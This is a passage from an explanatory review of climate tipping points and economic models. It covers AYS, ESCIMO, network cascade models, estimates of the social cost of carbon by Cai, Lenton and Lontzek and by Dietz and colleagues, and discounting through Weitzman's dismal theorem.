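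Policy can slow economic growth or make renewables cheaper. If the basic growth rate is 1.5% a year, the fossil state has only 175 billion tons of excess carbon, but output falls to $24 trillion, below the minimum. A rate of 2.7% gives 315 billion tons and about $44 trillion, which satisfies both limits. But society would have to restrain growth forever, because it would never switch to renewables.

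Kittel and colleagues estimate that in 2015 the world had to choose between two policies. It could stay within the limits through permanent restraint, or exceed the carbon limit for a time on its way to a green state where it would no longer need any policy. Growing emissions will eventually take the world over the carbon limit, which rules out the first option. If carbon dioxide rises by 3 ppm a year, it will pass 450 ppm in the early 2030s.

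Computer scientists have also used AYS to search for policies. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) keeps the same two limits and trains software to choose policies by trial and error. Wolf (2022), in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, compared four such programs. They learned to reach the green state from many starting points but failed from some because the feedbacks were too strong. A policy that the programs didn't find might still work from those points.

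### Moving a basin boundary by 7%

The renewable part of AYS can show what happens when a real threshold moves. To isolate it, hold output at its 2015 level of $70 trillion a year and ignore climate damage. Energy use is then 476 exajoules a year, and the stock of renewable knowledge S, which the model measures by past renewable energy production, changes at the rate

dS/dt = 476 · S² / (σ² + S²) − S/50

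The first term is this year's renewable production, and the second is forgetting. The parameter σ is the stock at which renewables cost the same as fossil fuels, and it is set to 4,000 exajoules in the standard version.

If S starts below a threshold, people forget faster than they learn, and renewables disappear. Above it, learning wins, and renewables eventually supply about 97% or more of all energy. Kittel and colleagues put the stock in 2015 at 500 exajoules. Lowering the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, through a carbon tax or a subsidy, reduces σ and moves the threshold:

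| Relative cost of renewables | Threshold | End state, starting from 500 exajoules | Excess carbon in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 692 exajoules | Fossil | 507 billion tons |
| 25% lower | 515 | Fossil | 507 billion tons |
| 30% lower | 480 | Renewable | 10 billion tons |
| 50% lower | 341 | Renewable | 7 billion tons |

The threshold falls by only 7% between the second and third rows, from 515 to 480 exajoules, but the end state changes completely. The difference would be easy to miss for decades, since after 50 years renewables supply 1.9% of energy with the smaller cost reduction and 2.5% with the larger one. With the larger reduction, they supply half of all energy after about 170 years.

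In the full model, the threshold also moves as the economy changes. A larger economy uses more energy, so it gains experience with renewables faster, which lowers the threshold.

The starting stock is just as uncertain as the threshold. Kittel and colleagues first estimated it at 1,000 exajoules, then halved it to be cautious. With 1,000 exajoules, the simplified model reaches the renewable state without any policy. The halved figure implies that renewables supplied only 1.5% of the world's energy in 2015, but hydropower alone supplied more than that.

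### Has permafrost already passed a point of no return?

Jorgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, later helped build ESCIMO, a simple simulation of the climate, ice, oceans and vegetation. In *An earth system model shows self-sustained melting of permafrost*, Randers and Goluke (2020) ran it to 2500. If emissions fall to zero by 2100, warming peaks at 2.3 °C around 2075, drops to 2 °C by 2150, then rises again to about 3 °C in 2500. The later rise occurs even if all emissions stop in 2020.

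Three feedbacks drive the warming: the loss of Arctic ice, carbon from thawing permafrost, and water vapour, which builds up in warmer air and traps more heat. Carbon dioxide falls for a time as the ocean and plants absorb it, but ice loss continues slowly and eventually restarts the warming.

Randers and Goluke found that emissions would have had to end between 1960 and 1970 at the latest to prevent this, when warming was still below about 0.5 °C. From 2020 onwards, people would have to remove the equivalent of at least 33 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the air every year to prevent it, about three quarters of what they emitted in 2022.

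Climate scientists were mostly sceptical in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. Richard Betts of the Met Office objected that better-tested models directly contradict many of ESCIMO's physical processes. Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter pointed out that its permafrost releases much more carbon than it does in more sophisticated models. Brian Hoskins of Imperial College London called ESCIMO a "toy model" that didn't deserve such publicity before researchers had tested its processes in more complex models. Phillip Williamson of the University of East Anglia was more sympathetic, because most climate models represent slow natural changes poorly.

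Other objections concern specific equations. In E&E News' *No, we haven't reached a climate "point of no return"*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argued that ESCIMO's treatment of water vapour conflicts with other models and that its warming from methane is probably too strong. The water vapour objection matters more because warming in ESCIMO continues even after carbon dioxide has returned to its pre-industrial level. The remaining feedbacks must then be strong enough to sustain the warming, and water vapour is the largest of them.

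Randers and Goluke had addressed some of these points in the paper. They admitted wrongly assuming that all permafrost carbon escapes as methane, when the true share is around 10%, but varying that share from zero to 100% didn't stop the later warming. They also compared their permafrost results with those of other models. By 2300, ESCIMO thaws 2 million square kilometres, against 3 to 5 million in the other models, but releases 175 billion tons of carbon. The other models range from a release of 66 billion tons to an uptake of 70 billion, though under a different emissions path.

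After publication, Randers repeated to the news agency AFP that, according to their models, emission cuts alone could no longer stop the thaw (EcoWatch, *Are We Really Past the Point of No Return on Climate?*). *Author Correction* (Randers and Goluke, 2021) replaced "melting", an error Betts had pointed out, with "thawing" and acknowledged that the model's name was culturally insensitive. Neither point addresses the objections to the physics. The original paper shows that slow feedbacks could in principle continue after emissions stop, but it is weak evidence that the real threshold lies at 0.5 °C.

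### How much the parameters decide

ESCIMO's creators defend the model partly by pointing to how well it fits past climate. They varied 14 of its about 100 parameters by up to 10% in 200 runs, and the later warming persisted. Larger changes can remove that warming, but they found it hard to do so and still reproduce the climate from 1850 to 2015. But the record up to 2015 can't be used to test how the feedbacks behave after 2150, when the model has no snow or ice left on land outside Greenland and Antarctica.

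The smaller models are even less tied to data, and some of their results depend on very small differences in parameter values. Without people, the carbon cycle in Nitzbon and colleagues' model can settle into either a forest or a desert state. With their published coefficients, a 5% increase in the basic rate at which plants and soils release carbon removes the forest state, and scientists don't know the global rate that precisely.

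The same model places today's world in the desert's basin of attraction, so the land would collapse even if people disappeared. But without people, the model also fails to reproduce how carbon stocks have changed since industrialisation. Nitzbon and colleagues treat this as a reason to include people, not as a prediction. Anderies and colleagues say they don't aim to predict the real carbon cycle.

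These models are therefore better at showing what behaviour is possible than at locating a threshold. Exact numbers determine the drain at which a forest disappears, or the year in which two paths separate, but they aren't needed to show that a system can recover very slowly or follow almost the same path towards two different ends.

### People who respond to warnings

Fixed rules also leave out how people would respond if they saw a collapse coming. In the third fossil-fuel run of Nitzbon and colleagues, vegetation declines for 500 years before the economy collapses, yet people keep harvesting by the same rule. Nitzbon and colleagues note that policy could change the biomass productivity that causes the collapse. DICE has the opposite fault because its planner has perfect foresight. Real societies fall between the two, so simulations with fixed rules probably overstate the likelihood of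 collapse, while models with a perfect planner understate how hard it is to avoid.

Newer world-system models simulate how people react to changing conditions. Earth4All, which Randers and co-authors published in 2022, simulates the world from 1980 to 2100 and includes measures of well-being and social tension. If well-being stagnates, tension rises and slows political reform. Warming reaches about 2.5 °C by 2100 in the scenario where policy continues much as before, and stays below 2 °C in the scenario with early and large reforms.

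FRIDA, a model from the European research project WorldTrans, goes further in testing its equations against data. Schoenberg, Blanz and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of FRIDA v2.1*, fitted it to 158 historical data series on the climate, population, economy, energy and farming. The model simulates people who form expectations and adjust them as conditions change, rather than an optimising planner. According to WorldTrans' *Model documentation*, climate change also affects how these people perceive climate risk, so a warning can change their behaviour before the damage is complete.

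One run of FRIDA takes a few seconds on a laptop, so Schoenberg and colleagues can test many combinations of parameters and report a range of outcomes. In these runs, climate change slows growth enough that the researchers consider three of the five standard economic scenarios in climate research too optimistic, even before adding new climate policy. *This is FRIDA (v2.1)* describes the model as never finished, because its developers update it as their knowledge changes.

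FRIDA's climate equations are a modified version of FaIR, the simple climate model from which DICE-2023 takes its four carbon reservoirs. Standard FaIR has no tipping elements, so modellers have to add them, as Deutloff did for permafrost and the Amazon. Fitting a model to data since 1980 can't locate a threshold the world hasn't yet crossed. FRIDA's runs end in 2150, when the renewed warming in ESCIMO begins.

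## Several tipping elements at once, and estimates of their total cost

Most of the economic models described so far contain a single tipping element. The real climate has several, and when one tips, it can raise or lower the chance that others will. Estimates of their combined cost vary widely. In one study tipping raises the social cost of carbon (SCC) by a quarter, and in another it raises it nearly eightfold. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about the planner rather than about the climate.

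### How one element affects another

Meltwater from Greenland makes the North Atlantic fresher, which weakens the AMOC and makes it more likely to tip. A weaker AMOC carries less heat north, which cools Greenland, slows the melting and makes the ice sheet less likely to tip.

In *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021) modelled four tipping elements and the links between them. They took the strength of each link from a survey of experts that Elmar Kriegler and co-authors published in 2009. The table shows the largest effect the experts considered possible.

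| Link | Effect on the second element's chance of tipping | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland to AMOC | Up to 10 times higher | Meltwater enters the North Atlantic |
| AMOC to Greenland | Up to 10 times lower | Less heat reaches the north |
| Greenland to West Antarctica | Up to 10 times higher | Rising seas lift ice that rests below sea level |
| West Antarctica to Greenland | Up to 2 times higher | The same, but less of Greenland's ice meets the sea |
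| AMOC to West Antarctica | Up to 1.5 times higher | Heat builds up in the Southern Ocean |
| West Antarctica to AMOC | Up to 3 times higher or lower | Meltwater has several opposing effects |
| AMOC to Amazon | Up to 2 to 4 times higher or lower | Rainfall shifts |

According to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a slower AMOC may bring more rain to the southern Amazon and less to the north, so its effect on the Amazon may differ by region.

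In a later review, *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades*, Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues (2024) find that many links between tipping elements are destabilising, though the uncertainties are large. They can't rule out cascades over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming. Above 2 °C, cascades could happen faster and include the AMOC or the Amazon. They also note that a part of the climate can pass on a disturbance without having a tipping point of its own, as Arctic summer sea ice may do.

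### When one tipping event sets off the next

Wunderling, Donges and colleagues describe each element with the curve used earlier for an ice sheet, and add a term for its neighbours:

τ_i · dx_i/dt = x_i − x_i³ + 0.385 · (T/T_i) + (d/10) · Σ s_ij · (x_j + 1)

Here x_i is the state of element i, near −1 when intact and near +1 when tipped. T is global warming, T_i is the element's own threshold, and τ_i sets how slowly it changes. The link from element j to element i has strength s_ij, and d scales all the links together. An intact neighbour adds almost nothing, because x_j + 1 is then close to zero. A tipped neighbour adds a push of about d·s/5, so the element's threshold moves to roughly

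T_i · (1 − 0.52 · d · s)

Suppose Greenland tips at 2 °C, the AMOC threshold is 4.75 °C (the middle of the model's range), and the link from Greenland to the AMOC has a strength of 5.

| Overall strength d | AMOC threshold once Greenland has melted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 °C | Greenland has no effect on the AMOC |
| 0.1 | 3.5 °C | The AMOC tips only after another 1.5 °C of warming |
| 0.2 | 2.3 °C | It tips after another 0.3 °C |
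| 0.3 | 1.0 °C | It tips with no further warming |

*What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (Klose, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) gives these cases different names. The middle two rows are two-phase cascades, in which the second element tips only if warming continues, so people may still be able to prevent it. The last row is a domino cascade, which is very hard to stop once it starts. In a joint cascade, both elements tip together.

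The distinction also affects early warning. The usual signs of critical slowing down give some warning of each transition in a two-phase cascade, but in a domino cascade they fail for the second element because its own conditions have not been moving towards its threshold. A planner relying on these signs could therefore anticipate Greenland's tipping but miss the AMOC's.

### What the network model shows

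Wunderling and colleagues ran their model about 3.7 million times with different thresholds and link strengths. In 61% of the runs, at least one element tips by 2 °C of warming. That figure is weak evidence about interactions, because the threshold ranges alone give a similar result. The model draws Greenland's threshold evenly from 0.8 to 3.2 °C and West Antarctica's from 0.8 to 5.5 °C, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of them lies below 2 °C. With the newer ranges and triangular distributions used earlier in the climate-science estimates, the chance would be about 87%.

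Interactions decide how many elements tip together:

| Strongest links allowed (d) | One element | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 13% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 21% | 15% | 3% |

Nobody knows the right value of d, so the share of runs with a cascade by 2 °C could be 5% or 39%. With the strongest links, the average threshold falls by about 1.2 °C for West Antarctica, 2.75 °C for the AMOC and 0.5 °C for the Amazon. Most of the fall happens as d rises to 0.2, and the thresholds then level off. The table for the AMOC suggests this is because the AMOC tips as soon as Greenland does once d is a little above 0.2, so stronger links can't make it tip any sooner.

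Greenland's threshold tends to rise, because a weaker AMOC cools it. In the network model this feedback protects only Greenland, although an earlier study suggested it might stabilise the whole climate system. Greenland starts up to 65% of the cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the AMOC 13%. The AMOC more often passes a cascade on than starts one. The Amazon starts none, but only because the model contains no link from it to any other element.

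Wunderling and colleagues describe the model as a way to generate hypotheses, not forecasts. They run each simulation until it stops changing, for at least 98,000 simulated years, and warming never falls during that time. In this model, Greenland takes 4,900 years to tip at 4 °C, so a cascade that starts there may do most of its economic damage thousands of years from now.

Warming that temporarily exceeds the Paris targets can still increase the risk of tipping. Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues (2023) studied such overshoots in *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades*. According to Stockholm University's *Overshooting climate targets could significantly increase risk for tipping cascades*, an overshoot could raise the tipping risk for several elements by more than 70%.

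### Three thresholds and one carbon tax

*Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, a draft study by Lemoine and Traeger (2014), puts three tipping points into an economic model with a planner. The first raises climate sensitivity from 3 to 5 °C, the second halves the rate at which carbon leaves the air, and the third makes damages rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square. The model has no direct links between them, such as meltwater. They interact because each one changes the carbon stock, the temperature or output, and higher temperatures make the others more likely.

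The planner believes that each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 7.8 °C. The bound is much higher than the 4.27 °C in their single-threshold model, but the first tipping point comes just as early on average. With n thresholds spread evenly between the record temperature T₀ and T̄, the expected temperature of the first is

T₀ + (T̄ − T₀)/(n + 1)

With T₀ at 0.73 °C, this gives 2.5 °C for one threshold below 4.27 °C and for three thresholds below 7.8 °C.

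| Possible tipping points | Optimal tax in 2015, per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| None | $5.70 |
| Weaker sinks | $6.80 |
| Higher sensitivity | $7.20 |
| Steeper damages | $8.10 |
| All three | $11 |

The three separate increases add up to $5.00, and the combined increase is about 5% larger. By 2050 it is 30% larger, and the three tipping points together raise the tax from $15.30 to $29.70. Cutting emissions to avoid one threshold also helps to avoid the others, which limits the combined increase because the planner doesn't need separate cuts for each. But higher climate sensitivity makes steeper damages more harmful, which adds to the combined increase because avoiding both is worth more than the sum of avoiding each alone.

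Lemoine and Traeger conclude that, as a first approximation, economists can study tipping points one at a time and add the results. This holds for thresholds that interact only through carbon, temperature and output. The conclusion doesn't cover direct links such as the one from Greenland to the AMOC.

The risk of all three tipping points lowers the peak temperature under the best policy from nearly 4 °C to just under 3 °C. In the 2016 published version, Lemoine and Traeger report that these tipping points also raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

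### From $15 to $116 with five elements

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, do include direct links between tipping elements. They added the AMOC, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions to a version of DSICE. When one element tips, the hazard rates of the others change by amounts taken from the same expert survey that Wunderling and colleagues used.

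In the model, each element, once tipped, eventually reduces world output by 5 to 15%, with the AMOC causing the largest loss. If all five tipped, the combined loss would be 38%. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek call these losses the most debatable part of the model because so few estimates exist.

The SCC in 2010 rises from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide, partly because of tipping and partly because the planner has different preferences. DICE uses a single parameter for both dislike of risk and reluctance to accept less consumption now in exchange for more later. The new planner has a separate parameter for each, and is both more averse to risk and more willing to shift consumption over time.

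| Planner | No tipping | Five tipping elements | Increase from tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in DICE | $15 | $28 | 1.9 times |
| New preferences | $36 | $116 | 3.2 times |

The same five elements therefore add $13 to the SCC with one planner and $80 with the other. Most of the difference comes from the second planner's greater willingness to shift consumption over time, which acts much like a lower discount rate when people expect to grow richer. With that greater willingness and a risk aversion even lower than in DICE, the SCC is $104. Raising risk aversion to the study's standard value adds another $12.

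Interactions between tipping elements account for $7 of the $116. Their average effect is small because some links raise the chance of further tipping and others lower it, but their effects can be large on particular paths. If Greenland tips first, the SCC jumps, because the AMOC is then more likely to collapse and preventing that is worth more. If the AMOC then tips, the SCC falls sharply, because the most expensive loss can no longer be avoided. In one simulated path, the later loss of the Amazon halves the SCC, with only West Antarctica left to protect.

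The planner responds by cutting emissions by 56% at once and by 100% in 2050. Warming levels off at about 1.4 °C, and the chance of any tipping by 2100 is 11%, compared with 46% without the extra cuts. This path is no longer available, because its carbon dioxide concentration peaks at 415 ppm in the 2030s and the real concentration was already 422.5 ppm in 2024. DICE also makes it too easy to stop warming, because it lets the planner change emissions instantly and its ocean absorbs too much carbon.

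Varying the losses and the time they take to develop gives an SCC between $50 and $166, compared with the $36 the same planner would choose without tipping.

### Tipping risk in an uncertain economy

With a single representative tipping element, the SCC in 2005 rises from $38 to $189 per ton of carbon in DSICE ($10 to $52 per ton of carbon dioxide). As described earlier, about half of that rise, in proportional terms, comes from the planner's preferences.

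The full DSICE study adds random changes in economic growth to the risk of tipping. Cai and colleagues find an SCC of $61 per ton of carbon with growth risk alone and $125 with both risks. Tipping risk roughly doubles the SCC, as it does when growth is certain. But the SCC with both risks is lower than the $189 for tipping alone, so a modeller can't estimate the joint effect by adding the separate effects. With harsher but still plausible assumptions about tipping, the SCC with both risks rises to $354, or $97 per ton of carbon dioxide.

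### Eight elements and a rise of a quarter

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) found 52 economic studies of tipping points and kept the 21 with some basis in climate physics. They rebuilt models of eight elements from that literature inside a single IAM, rather than choosing a loss for each element themselves. Their model calculates damages country by country. It has no planner to choose emissions, so emissions follow a fixed scenario. The SCC is for a ton emitted in 2020.

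| Tipping element | Change in the SCC |
|---|---|
| Methane hydrates in the seabed | +13.1% |
| Permafrost carbon | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| AMOC slowdown | −1.4% |
| Weakening ice and snow feedback | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% |

All eight tipping elements together raise the SCC from $52 to $65 per ton of carbon dioxide. More than half of the increase comes from methane hydrates, although the evidence is against a sudden release. The increase could range from 4.1% to 49.2%, depending on the methane release scenario. The eight separate effects add up almost exactly to the total, so leaving out hydrates would reduce the increase to about 11%.

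The ice and snow feedback has a negative sign because standard models already assume that each degree of warming exposes the same amount of dark land and water. In reality, the feedback weakens as the world warms because less ice is left to lose.

The Amazon adds very little to the total because the model counts only the carbon that dieback releases, which is 50 billion tons over 50 years, or about five years of fossil-fuel and industrial emissions. It leaves out the loss of species and of the forest's other benefits to people. The ice-sheet models also produce less sea-level rise than the more detailed models that the IPCC reviewed in 2013. For these reasons, Dietz and colleagues say their total is probably an underestimate.

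Interactions again make little difference on average. They add 1.3 percentage points when the model includes only the six elements that raise costs, and nothing overall when it includes all eight. The study covers 44 of the 56 possible links between elements.

In the main results, the mean increase in the SCC is 24.5%, which is larger than the increase in three quarters of the runs because a few very bad outcomes pull the mean up. When Dietz and colleagues let the main economic and physical assumptions vary together, the mean increase rises to 42.8%, with a 95% range from −0.3% to +186%. The SCC at least doubles in about one run in ten.

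Tipping raises the social cost of carbon (SCC) in 98% of countries but barely changes how unequally climate damage is distributed among countries. It also makes future living standards harder to predict, widening the spread of possible consumption per person in 2050, relative to the average, by 79%.

### Would a slower AMOC cost anything?

Economic assumptions about the AMOC differ widely. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assume that its tipping destroys 15% of world output, and some earlier work with DICE linked a collapse to a loss of 25 to 30%, comparable to the Great Depression. Dietz and colleagues find that a slowdown reduces the cost of climate change, and that a stronger slowdown reduces it more. In their study, the SCC falls by 5.7% if the circulation weakens by two thirds.

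The model represents a weaker AMOC only as a change in each country's temperature, and doesn't assume that it is good for the world in general. North-western Europe has large economies and would otherwise warm, so cooling from the AMOC offsets some of the damage there, while parts of central Asia lose. The calculation leaves out changes in rainfall, wind, marine life and ocean acidity, and a collapse could bring costs that a slowdown does not.

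The table's AMOC estimate also omits the effect on carbon. Felix Schaumann and Eduardo Alastrué de Asenjo reported in 2025 that a weaker AMOC reduces the ocean's uptake of carbon dioxide, which leaves more in the air and raises the SCC. The negative estimate in the table reflects only local temperatures, so its sign could change once a model counts the other effects.

### Damage to the level or the growth of income

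Economists disagree about whether a hot year only lowers income in that year or also makes every later year poorer. Heat might cut a harvest, which is a loss of level. It might also reduce investment or slow the growth of productivity, and then the loss carries forward. Dietz and colleagues allow for both by starting each year's income from a mixture:

starting income = φ · (income without climate change) + (1 − φ) · (last year's actual income)

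If φ is 1, the economy recovers completely from last year's damage before this year's arrives. If φ is 0, it never recovers. Suppose that climate change takes 1% of income every year for 50 years. The mixture then gives these losses by the end:

| φ | Income lost after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 (level only) | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0 (growth only) | 39.5% |

Most of the change occurs when φ is close to zero, because even a slight tendency to recover stops losses from piling up indefinitely. Dietz and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. The percentage effect of tipping is fairly stable over most of the range of φ, but with pure growth damages it jumps to 87% and the SCC reaches thousands of dollars. They set φ to 0.5 in their main results because the evidence doesn't clearly favour either extreme.

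### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table sets the assumptions side by side. All amounts are per ton of carbon dioxide, but in the prices of different years.

| | DSICE, one element | Lemoine and Traeger, three | Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, five | Dietz and colleagues, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC or tax without and with tipping | $10 and $52 | $5.70 and $11 | $15 and $116 | $52 and $65 |
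| Increase with the same planner | 1.3 to 2 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 or 3.2 times | 1.25 times |
| Emissions path | Chosen by the planner | Chosen by the planner | Chosen by the planner | Fixed medium scenario |
| Damage from tipping | 5% of output on average | More warming, weaker sinks, steeper damages | 5 to 15% of output each | About 1% of consumption at 3 °C |
| Aversion to risk | Higher than in DICE | As in DICE | Higher than in DICE | Similar to DICE |
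| Interactions | None | Through carbon, warming and output | Direct links between elements | Most possible links |
| Damage to level or growth | Level | Level | Level | Half and half |

Holding the planner's preferences constant removes much of the disagreement. The nearly eightfold rise shrinks to 3.2 times, or to 1.9 times with DICE's preferences. Percentage increases are also misleading when the starting values differ. A 24.5% rise on $52 is about $13, which is more than twice the dollar increase in Lemoine and Traeger's near-doubling and about the same as the increase from the five elements with DICE's preferences.

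The emissions path probably explains little of the difference between estimates, since Dietz and colleagues get similar percentages across several scenarios. Interactions between tipping elements also explain little. Risk aversion can matter more. When they raise the parameter that controls it from 1.5 to 2, the average effect of tipping increases from 24.5% to 58.2%, though the effect in the median run is only 22%. The increase comes from a few disastrous runs, to which a more risk-averse planner gives more weight.

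The remaining difference between the two estimates is mostly in the size of the loss. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assume large losses directly, with little evidence for the exact numbers. Dietz and colleagues calculate losses from physical changes, so they count only harm that has already been modelled. The true cost could be higher than Dietz and colleagues estimate but still far below Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's figure.

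### The objection by Keen and co-authors

Dietz and colleagues, who produced the lower estimate, fitted a curve to their output and found that tipping points reduce consumption by about 1% at 3 °C of warming and 1.4% at 6 °C. The strongest public criticism of the estimate comes from Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022), who consider such small losses inconceivable in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. The Earth was last 6 °C warmer about 40 million years ago, and they can't see how losing critical parts of today's climate could reduce consumption so little. Timothy Lenton also co-wrote the study with the $116 figure.

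They make three further points. A quadratic curve can't reproduce tipping. The model of the AMOC comes from a paper in which losing the circulation raises world output, although other research predicts a catastrophic fall in food production. And a function that Dietz and colleagues used for harm outside the market, such as damage to ecosystems, rests on an arbitrary number. It sets the loss at 2% for 2.5 °C of warming, which gives

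loss = 0.0032 · T²

The 2% came from government spending on the environment in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by only 0.5 °C. Keen and colleagues argue that the curve should pass through 2% at 0.5 °C instead:

loss = 0.08 · T²

The first curve reaches a total loss at 17.7 °C, the second at about 3.5 °C.

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answer that the 1.4% is only the extra damage from tipping, on top of much larger damage from ordinary warming. They say their main results don't use the disputed function, and that adding it raises the effect of tipping only from 24.5% to 26.9%. They argue that the critics' recalibration would make sense only if all American environmental spending in the 1990s had been directed at climate change. They agree that their numbers are probably too low and that losses would be much larger if warming slowed economic growth,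 but say recent evidence doesn't support pure growth damages.

The reply answers the technical points well. The quadratic curve summarises results that have already been calculated, and the SCC doesn't depend on it. The curve also covers 2020 to 2200, when an ice sheet that has passed its threshold will still have most of its ice, so 1.4% isn't the cost of a world in which every element has finished tipping. But the objection about missing harm is still valid, because a model that counts only the Amazon's carbon and the AMOC's effect on temperature can't show that losing them would do little harm.

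### Whether official figures include tipping

Official estimates have mostly left out specific tipping elements. In 2010 the US government used three simple IAMs to estimate a cost of $21 per ton of carbon dioxide, which it later raised to $33. One was PAGE, which includes a random discontinuity. Another was DICE, where a smooth allowance for catastrophes made up about half of the damage at 1 °C, as Lemoine and Traeger point out. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 came from newer models but still omitted most tipping elements.

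DICE-2023 accounts for tipping by adding a 1% loss at 3 °C, taken from Dietz and colleagues. Because it assumes this loss rises with the square of warming, its estimate for 6 °C is nearly three times the one that Keen and colleagues found impossibly low.

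## Discounting, catastrophe and the very long run

An ice sheet that passes its threshold this century may do most of its damage after 2300. What that damage is worth today depends on the discount rate, which economists usually take from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η·g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, gives later people less weight only because they live later.

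The Stern Review set δ close to zero on ethical grounds. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the formula matches market returns on capital. *Discounting Nordhaus* objects that this in effect gives the planner the preferences of the people who own capital.

| δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion lost in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 2% | 4% | $8 million |
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 2% | $2.6 billion |
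| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% | $51 billion |

The last two rows differ only in expected growth. Growth matters for tipping because a loss that slows it also lowers the rate at which the planner should discount that loss. In *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), a report on the effects of climate change over thousands of years, John Halstead points out that many poorer countries have never had sustained growth and that some may end up poorer than today. If consumption shrinks and δ is zero, the discount rate is negative, and a dollar lost later counts for more than a dollar lost now.

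### When the location of a slow threshold matters

Suppose crossing an ice sheet's threshold costs the world $1 trillion a year for ever, starting in 300 years. As in the earlier example of a known threshold, the best path would peak at 3 °C if there were no threshold, and holding the peak to a lower temperature P costs 4·(3 − P)², here in trillions of dollars today.

| Discount rate | Value today of the loss | Thresholds worth avoiding | Chance that Greenland's threshold is among them |
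|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.2 billion | 2.99 to 3 °C | 0.1% |
| 2% | $134 billion | 2.82 to 3 °C | 4% |
| 1% | $5.1 trillion | 1.87 to 3 °C | 44% |

The last column uses the triangular distribution for Greenland's threshold from the climate-science estimates. With discounting at 4%, the planner follows almost the same path wherever the threshold lies, so better ice-sheet science would hardly change policy. With discounting at 1%, moving the threshold from 1.8 to 2 °C lowers optimal peak warming from 3 to 2 °C.

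A model that stops in 2300 would leave out this loss at any discount rate, because the loss starts after that year. Many studies stop even earlier. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, argue that the usual cutoff of 2100 leads people to underestimate long-term warming and catastrophe. For example, Halstead expects sea level to rise by about 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years under current policies.

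A model that stops early can leave out much of the damage, even when the damage starts immediately. The next table shows the share of a loss's present value that is omitted, assuming the loss begins in 2026 and grows by the same amount every year.

| Discount rate | Left out by stopping in 2100 | Left out by stopping in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 21% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 57% | 3% |
| 1% | 83% | 24% |

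A horizon of 2300 is therefore long enough for this kind of loss at a discount rate of 4% but not at 1%. A modeller who chooses a low rate for the sake of future people also needs either a long horizon or a value for the state of the world in the model's last year, including any ice already bound to melt.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In these examples, the planner knows how large the loss will be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what happens when nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the loss.

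Uncertain growth adds a term to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + η·g − ½·η²·s²

where s is the standard deviation of growth. With δ at zero, η at 2 and g at 2%, the rate is 4% if growth is certain, 2% if s is 10%, and −0.5% if s is 15%. A large enough s can therefore outweigh any choice of δ. But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, and few of those come from disasters.

In Weitzman's argument, the value of an extra unit of future consumption rises in proportion to C^−η as consumption C falls towards zero, but the probability of such low consumption also falls. The expected value of an extra unit is finite only if the probability falls fast enough to offset the rising value.

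The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. If that logarithm follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of very low consumption falls fast enough to offset the rise in value. If the planner has to estimate the spread, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail in Weitzman's sense, meaning that the probability falls more slowly than exponentially. The rise in value then eventually outweighs the fall in probability.

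The table shows this for η = 2. The distributions are centred on today's consumption and have a spread of 1, and the Student-t has ten degrees of freedom. The last two columns show the value of an extra unit multiplied by the probability density.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit, compared with today | Value × probability, normal | Value × probability, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 55 times | 2.9 | 3.3 |
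| 0.7% | 22,000 times | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 0.005% | 485 million times | Almost 0 | 350 |

The planner can ignore the worst outcomes under the normal distribution, but under the Student-t each worse outcome adds more to the expected loss of welfare than the last, so the expected loss has no limit. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected loss remains unlimited with any finite amount of data.

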